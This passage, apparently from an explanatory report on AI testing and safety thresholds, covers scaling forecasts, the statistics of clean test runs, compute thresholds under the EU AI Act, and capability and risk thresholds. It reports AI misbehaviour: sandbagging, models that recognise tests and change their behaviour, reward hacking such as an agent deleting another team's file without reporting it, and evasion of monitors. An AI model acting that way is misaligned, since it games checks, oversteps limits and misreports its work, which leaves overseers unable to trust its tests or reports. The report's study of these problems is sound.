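where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times as much compute and brings the loss down to 1.81. OpenAI used a similar method to predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

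We can't infer from a loss of 1.81 whether the model can break into a bank's computers, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect only a tiny share of it.

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how suddenly such skills appear. That year, Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right:

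| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily at each step, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the reported jumps in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

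This finding offers only limited reassurance about safety, because an attacker who needs all ten steps gains little from completing nine. The sudden curve therefore describes the danger better. Testers can still use the finding to anticipate a jump by scoring each step separately, as AISI does when it counts how far a model gets through a simulated network.

Later studies support parts of both positions. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities appeared only once a model's loss fell below a certain level, even when scored on a continuous scale. The same year, Schaeffer and others showed that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, and those probabilities shift erratically as models grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists sudden changes with scale among the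 limitations of its safety argument.

Expert forecasts were too low in 2026. AISI expected no model released that year to break into its hardest simulated network, but two did. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected the near-doubling in speed that they found at Anthropic (their interval runs from 1.3 to 3 times). The formulas for loss would not have helped much, because they cover only pre-training and much of the recent progress comes from later stages.

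### What a failed test leaves open

Testers try only a few combinations of prompt, tools and budget, and people go on trying others for years after release.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's test result. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems, and an OpenAI model's score rose from 18% to 79%. The weights were the same, so a test without that sentence would have badly underestimated the model. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements of this kind, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and estimated that most of them helped as much on relevant benchmarks as training with at least five times the compute. The improvements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

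The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, testers who try it ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no successes (0.98¹⁰). A criminal who can try 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success.

Testers may also choose tasks that don't show the model at its best. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can now do work on the MirrorCode benchmark that would take people weeks. The benchmark requires agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. That same month, GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11 hours on METR's usual tasks.

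Testers sometimes know that a test has fallen short. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company considered the model "under-elicited" on this test, which made it less confident in the result, and it had no other test to rely on.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, one possible reason in Anthropic's report is that a poor result could make the model's release more likely. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the ability without it. This is encouraging for developers, but outside testers often can't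 retrain the model they are testing.

### Three thousand clean runs

To predict what a model will do in use, testers need to know how often it fails. Suppose the software firm behind the payments agent tests it on 3,000 invoices and it never pays a fraudster. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The firm can set this equal to 5% to find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

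p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than about once in 1,000 runs. If customers run the agent a million times a day, that could still mean about 1,000 failures a day. The test results are also consistent with a true failure rate of zero. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors a shortcut for this calculation, which is to divide three by the number of trials when none has failed.

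| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Running any elaborate test the three million times needed for the last row would be impractical. At $168 a run, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at AISI's hardest network, those runs would cost about $500 million. The developer would also have to justify applying the old results each time it changed the model.

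### Why the real rate could be higher

The calculation assumes that every run is independent. In practice, testers write a limited number of scenarios and repeat each one many times. If the agent handles a scenario safely once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is how strongly results within a scenario resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With 30 scenarios, 100 repeats of each and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth

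3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate is then about 5% instead of 0.1%. The firm can't even estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same.

Failures in use may also come in clusters. An average of 1,000 a day could mean almost none for months and then 100,000 in one afternoon, after criminals find and share wording that fools the agent.

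The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of what the agent will encounter. If none of the 3,000 invoices had a new bank account number, the test does not measure how the agent handles the most common kind of invoice fraud. Customers will connect the agent to tools the firm never tried, and fraudsters will look for cases the testers missed. OpenAI's troubles in May 2026 began with a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible, so testers could hardly have planned for it.

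Researchers have had some success predicting one kind of test result from another. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 29 short tests of misaligned motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitors. They multiplied the three results into a single score, on the theory that a model needs all three to escape control. Then they put the models through 400 longer simulated cases and counted a failure when a model both achieved a harmful goal and got past a monitor.

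The score correlated strongly with each model's average failure rate (r = 0.84) and less strongly with its failure rate in particular scenarios (r = 0.57). With only 13 models, the first correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.54 and 0.95, and five of the models are from the Qwen family. The researchers also built the longer scenarios from the same components as the short tests, so some agreement was expected. The study suggests that short tests can help rank models by risk, but it did not compare results from either the short tests or the longer scenarios with how the models behave in real use.

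### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may notice that it is being tested because the scenario is too neat or the names sound invented. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised a test and behaved differently as a result. According to Kumari, the company reported that this may happen more consistently than researchers believe and that its methods for measuring the problem are imperfect.

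If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no such evidence, and more runs of the same kind would not help.

Recognising a test doesn't always lead a model to behave better. In the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the models kept acting as if they were in a simulation after reaching real systems. A model can be dangerous because it confuses tests with real life, in either direction, and more realistic tests address only part of this problem. Anthropic is working to make its tests more realistic, but it can't rule out that a more capable model will notice details its testers overlook.

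### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan published one of the most detailed public measurements of how AI agents behave when nobody tells them to misbehave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

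| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

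These are averages over 25 scenarios, and they don't show how often a customer's agent will cheat. The real rate may be lower, because many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut, or higher on tasks that offer more temptation. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode. That was an older model, but the tasks probably explain part of the difference from 4.1%. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested earlier models, found that small changes to the prompt shifted the results enough to make such tests noisy and easy to game.

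Researchers can count only the cheating they detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can tell when an agent takes one. This works well for planted shortcuts but can't reveal ones nobody thought of. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its cheating figures as detections by its current tool and makes no absolute claim about any model, while AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

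A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much damage each case does. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about more serious settings. That is plausible, but the tracker doesn't test it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI has warned that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect.

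### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic used evidence of this kind to argue that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" because it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

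METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to their safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

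Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It describes such misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Four moderate arguments can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. But a model that recognises tests would undermine the evidence from the alignment tests and probably also the experience with earlier models, since much of that experience comes from tests too.

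When a model's risk is low because its abilities are limited, the risk has to be reassessed with every new model. METR's later findings suggest that this could matter soon. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

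### Governing what nobody can predict

Drug regulators have long worked without perfect predictions. A trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000. Regulators approve drugs despite this uncertainty, then collect reports from doctors and withdraw a drug if necessary. Governments and developers can treat AI models in much the same way.

*Staged release* limits the damage from a bad prediction. If the payments agent fails once in 1,000 runs, limiting the release to 10,000 runs a day will produce about ten failures a day on real customers' invoices, instead of the 1,000 expected from a million runs. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence until June. Chief executive Dario Amodei says this gave many companies time to secure their systems, in a reply reproduced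 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Staging doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights, and it can't prevent accidents during training.

Continued monitoring can catch failures that tests missed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* found that none of the agents in its collection had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But a collection of known incidents leaves out any that an agent hid successfully. Monitoring also creates a lot of work. If a system completes a million runs a day and 1,000 of them fail, a monitor that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs would produce 900 real alerts and almost 10,000 false ones each day.

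Incident data can help settle a question that tests left uncertain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the company's evidence, including a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field in the months since its release.

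A lack of reported incidents is good evidence only if someone is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse.

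Monitoring and incident reports work best for failures that are frequent enough to notice and small enough to survive. If a single failure could start a pandemic, developers can't wait for that data and need a *safety margin*, which means acting while tests still show the model to be some way short of the dangerous level. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs another three to build stronger safeguards. If the length of tasks its agents can complete doubles every 4.6 months, it will grow about 2.5-fold in those six months (2^(6/4.6)), so the developer should start work when its agents reach 40% of the dangerous length. If progress became twice as fast, the same six months would require a sixfold margin, and a sudden jump in ability could exceed even that.

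## What should a safety threshold measure, and where should it be set?

To keep a safety margin, a developer or government has to choose what to measure and what level should trigger action. A city that wanted safer roads could limit cars' engine size, their top speed or the number of deaths it expected them to cause. Inspectors can check engine size at the factory, but it is a poor guide to how people will drive. The city cares about expected deaths, but they are much harder to estimate. AI thresholds involve a similar choice between what is easy to measure and what matters.

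| Threshold | Earliest measurement | Link to harm | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Loose | Train a small model on a large one's answers, or rely on more computation during use |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Closer, but leaves out who will use the model and for what | Test half-heartedly, or word the threshold vaguely |
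| Risk | After someone has estimated how often people will misuse the model and how well its safeguards work | Direct, if the estimates are right | Choose convenient estimates |

### Counting the operations in Llama 3.1

The six operations per weight per token in the rule of thumb for pre-training come from two steps. When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds the other four. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion weights (also called parameters) and 15.6 trillion tokens:

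6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it is above the EU threshold but below California's.

A regulator can check the figure against the hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, describe this method as the main alternative to counting weights and tokens. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and used roughly 40% of that capacity. This gives

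3.08 × 10⁷ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The second result is about 16% higher, perhaps because the hours include restarts and later training. A gap of that size doesn't matter for Llama 3.1, but it could determine whether a model close to the threshold falls above or below it.

Outsiders who lack these figures have to estimate them. The research group Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the EU threshold, but Epoch's method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, just over it. Epoch does not use the method for models that reason at length before answering.

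Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look, because developers can quantify it early and outsiders can verify it. Epoch's errors suggest that outsiders can verify it only if developers have to open their records.

### How the EU line came to cover so many models

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations in December 2023, when few models exceeded it. One was GPT-4, which Epoch estimates took 2.1 × 10²⁵. By about mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above the threshold and could not rule out another 22. Many more firms could now afford training on this scale. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and Anthropic's comments suggest that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and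 Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

This is awkward for the EU because the Act reserves the category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a model leaves the category as others overtake it. GPT-4 is no longer among the most advanced models, but it can still help a criminal as much as it could in 2023. Raising the threshold makes sense if regulators mainly want to look for unknown abilities at the frontier, but much less sense if they are worried about a known ability, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute each year.

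Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for three years, developers would need about a twenty-third as much compute for the same performance (2^(36/8) ≈ 23). A training run of 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 would then match the performance of one of 2.3 × 10²⁶ in late 2023. The estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, so compute needs could fall by a factor of anywhere from 6 to about 150 over the three years.

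According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission could raise the threshold to spare more firms the extra duties, or lower it because the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how much developers could do with less compute. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help their own firms. The French company Mistral has two models on Epoch's list, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt both.

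The European Commission has been slow to decide whether to change the compute threshold. It can do so without reopening the Act, and its *General FAQ* acknowledges that it must when technology requires it. In October 2025 it published six outside studies on how to classify models. An internal note of February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens more models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold appears to have stayed at 10²⁵ up to December 2026, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

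Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would only temporarily reduce the number of models it covers. Among the models for which Epoch AI gave a figure in 2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10²⁶, and the estimate for Claude was speculative. But Epoch projects that more than 200 models will exceed it by 2030. The Commission has also considered adding thresholds, so that a model slightly over 10²⁵ would not have the same status as one trained with a hundred times as much compute.

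The Act lets the Commission correct individual mistakes. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite being over the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that is under it. The exact number therefore matters less as long as few models are near it. With 300 models over the threshold, the Commission could spend much of its time on developers' objections.

### Abilities that a compute total misses

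The Act counts the operations used in later training as well as in pre-training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by calling part of the work "fine-tuning". The rules are looser when another company does the later training. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could therefore use 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a new model, to make Llama better at hacking without taking on those duties. The Commission might still object, because the guidelines are not binding and it promises to consider each case.

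Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a bigger problem. Suppose a firm trains a model with 20 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, a trillion of which came from a model with 400 billion weights. The training takes

6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations.

Producing text takes about two operations per weight per token, so the larger model used 8 × 10²³ operations to write its trillion tokens. The Act counts these operations too, but the total of 1.4 × 10²⁴ is only a seventh of the EU threshold. The small model may nevertheless have acquired much of the large one's skill. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from does. That brings it under the Act's basic rules but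 does not settle whether it poses systemic risk.

A threshold on training compute also leaves out the computation a model does during use. A model the size of Llama 3.1 needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. A million tokens of reasoning would take about one fifty-millionth of its training compute, but might let it solve a problem that it fails when it answers immediately.

The Commission's outside studies suggest other ways to classify models. One in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would combine many benchmark scores into one or a few numbers that capture what the benchmarks have in common, then compare each model with the most advanced ones. This would cover a distilled model that performs like its teacher, but it would also give developers near the threshold a reason to score badly on purpose. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach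 as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes considering how widely people use a model, because a small bias in a very popular product can affect millions. Reach is a sensible measure for that kind of harm, but regulators can't observe it before release, and it doesn't capture harms that a single user could cause, such as a bioweapon attack.

Compute is still useful for deciding early which models to examine, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

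### How three companies word their capability thresholds

Developers set most capability thresholds themselves, and many promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which have such thresholds. The thresholds most often cover biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. The table paraphrases the lower thresholds of three leading developers as they stood in late 2025.

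| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
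| Hacking | Under study, with no fixed threshold | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

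In their thresholds, Anthropic and OpenAI describe what a model can do for a particular kind of person, so testers can recruit such people and run a trial. Google DeepMind's biological threshold is closer to a risk threshold. It better describes what matters but is harder to test, because someone has to estimate how many such people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also set higher biological thresholds. Anthropic's applied to a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately well-resourced state. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can do all the laboratory work itself when connected to the right equipment.

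Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on what it is compared with. OpenAI measures help in biology against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which seems to exclude help that people could get from a rival's model. If each new model gives attackers 10% more help than the one before, no single model looks important, but after ten models attackers will have about 2.6 times as much help (1.1¹⁰). Comparing each model with its latest rival would not reveal this increase, so detecting it requires a fixed baseline.

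Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" are open to interpretation. A developer could describe the 1.4-fold improvement estimated in the Massachusetts laboratory trial, for example, as either modest or alarming, because a person who must complete five separate steps, each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, would be 5.4 times as likely to complete them all (1.4⁵).

The thresholds for AI research would also give warnings at different times. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores at Anthropic. If AI caused it, a similar acceleration at Google DeepMind would arguably meet that company's threshold, even if no model there could replace an entry-level researcher. But a threshold that is met only after progress has accelerated leaves little time to prepare. Google DeepMind compensates by setting lower "alert thresholds" for its tests.

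Numerical thresholds would remove some of this vagueness. METR notes that xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores in their policies. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement about "meaningful" help, but a developer can lower the score by training the model to refuse the benchmark's questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

### Which thresholds have models crossed?

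Developers often treat a threshold as crossed when they can't rule out that a model has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them.

In biology, Anthropic now uses a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its September 2026 system card treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

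OpenAI now rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks its own test results support that rating.

Judgements about models' ability to do AI research are less certain. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models below "High", but METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Acting on "we can't rule it out" gives developers a reason to improve weak tests, because those with weak tests have to add safeguards sooner. But the developer also writes the threshold, chooses the tests and decides how much doubt is too much. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, limits this freedom slightly. It asks developers to define measurable levels for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If "Critical" is still the top of OpenAI's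 scale, the company would need another level above it for hacking.

### A risk threshold in numbers

American aviation regulators already use a risk threshold. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's summary of a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, reports that some participants doubted such a number could be set for AI, because frontier models are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when that industry began to discuss thresholds.

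An invented example shows what such a threshold would require. Suppose that people around the world make 100 attempts a year to cause a pandemic with an engineered virus, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The expected number of pandemics from this cause is

100 × 0.00001 = 0.001 a year,

or one every thousand years. A new model triples the chance of success, which raises the number to 0.003 and so adds 0.002. If society tolerates an addition of 0.0001, the developer's safeguards must remove

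(0.002 − 0.0001) ÷ 0.002 = 95% of the added risk.

Removing 95% of the risk is harder than refusing 95% of dangerous requests, because people can reword a refused request and try again. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can remove its refusals.

The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows:

| Change to the example | Pandemics added per year | Share that safeguards must remove |
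|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 95% |
| 1,000 attempts a year | 0.02 | 99.5% |
| Initial chance of 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 99.95% |
| Initial chance of 1 in 10 million | 0.00002 | None |
| Model multiplies the chance by 1.5 | 0.0005 | 80% |

People who plan such attacks hide them, so any count of attempts is a guess, and a helpful model might encourage more people to try. The initial chance of success is just as hard to know. Even if researchers knew that 100 attempts a year had failed for 30 years, those 3,000 failures would be compatible with a chance as high as 1 in 1,000, just as 3,000 clean test runs would be. At that rate, the developer would need safeguards that remove 99.95% of the added risk instead of 95%.

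Uplift trials can help estimate how much a model multiplies the chance that an attack succeeds, but they test only a few of the steps, using harmless substitutes. Developers can measure how often attackers get past a safeguard in tests, but not how persistent real attackers will be. A risk threshold also has to cover severity as well as likelihood, and the number of deaths an attack would cause is uncertain too.

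### From tolerable risk to a test that someone can run

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they state directly how much harm is too much, but are much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

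In the pandemic example, suppose the developer's existing safeguards remove 80% of any added risk. To stay within the tolerated 0.0001, the model may add at most 0.0005 before safeguards. The developer can therefore set the capability threshold at a 1.5-fold increase in attackers' chance of success, above which the existing safeguards are not enough.

This is an improvement on "significantly" because critics can see where the number came from and dispute each step, but it would still be difficult to apply. The laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1.5, so even the largest public trial in biology could not have shown whether its models exceeded the limit. The limit also depends on every guess used to calculate it. If the true number of attempts is ten times higher, the limit falls from 1.5 to 1.05, a difference too small for any practical trial to detect.

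Koessler and her co-authors want decisions to rely more directly on risk estimates if those estimates become more reliable. They also think governments are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds in the end.

### What experts think

The largest survey on these questions, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), was a joint project of researchers at institutions including the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 (44%) responded. The respondents worked in universities, government, companies and civil society, and almost a third lived in the United States. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

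| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions on release | 1.22 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
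| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block release | 0.00 |

The experts wanted risk estimates to influence decisions but were evenly balanced on letting them dictate the outcome, which is close to what Koessler and her co-authors recommend. They were divided on using compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny, though on average they mildly supported it (0.68). Participants from companies leaned slightly against this (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Companies would bear the burden of that scrutiny, but they may also know more about compute's weaknesses as a measure. The comparison probably includes only about 25 people from companies, so it isn't precise.

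A separate public consultation, which received 45 responses, had similar results. Of the people who discussed compute, 26 said it should complement other thresholds. Only three thought it was sufficient by itself, and four strongly opposed using it.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have suggested they are. Many participants came from the OECD's network of policy experts, who may favour regulation more than AI researchers do. The survey also predates most of the developments that now make compute a weaker guide, so support for using it might be lower today.

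### Who should decide how much risk is tolerable?

The experts surveyed firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Some worried that the public knows too little about the technology to contribute much.

That worry applies only to the factual part of the decision. People with access to the model or to intelligence reports are best placed to estimate how often people attempt an attack and how much a model helps them. Whether an extra 0.0001 pandemics a year is acceptable is a value judgement, and knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone to make it on other people's behalf. Participants in the Paris discussion warned that a precise-looking probability can hide this judgement.

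One method is to set the threshold at a level of risk that people already accept, for example when they drive. The experts in the survey were neutral on this (−0.02). A good reason for caution is Chauncey Starr's estimate, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from the journey, but most people killed by an engineered pandemic would have had no say in releasing the model that made it possible.

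Standards from other industries can give contradictory answers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death below about one in a million as broadly acceptable for an individual. The unprotected model in the example adds a one in 500 chance of a pandemic each year. If that pandemic killed a million people, the model would add 2,000 expected deaths a year. Spread over eight billion people, that is a risk of one in four million each, so the model would pass without any safeguards. But the same document regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 a year, and the model would exceed that limit by a factor of ten. The standard for large accidents is more relevant here, since a standard designed to protect each individual can permit a catastrophe.

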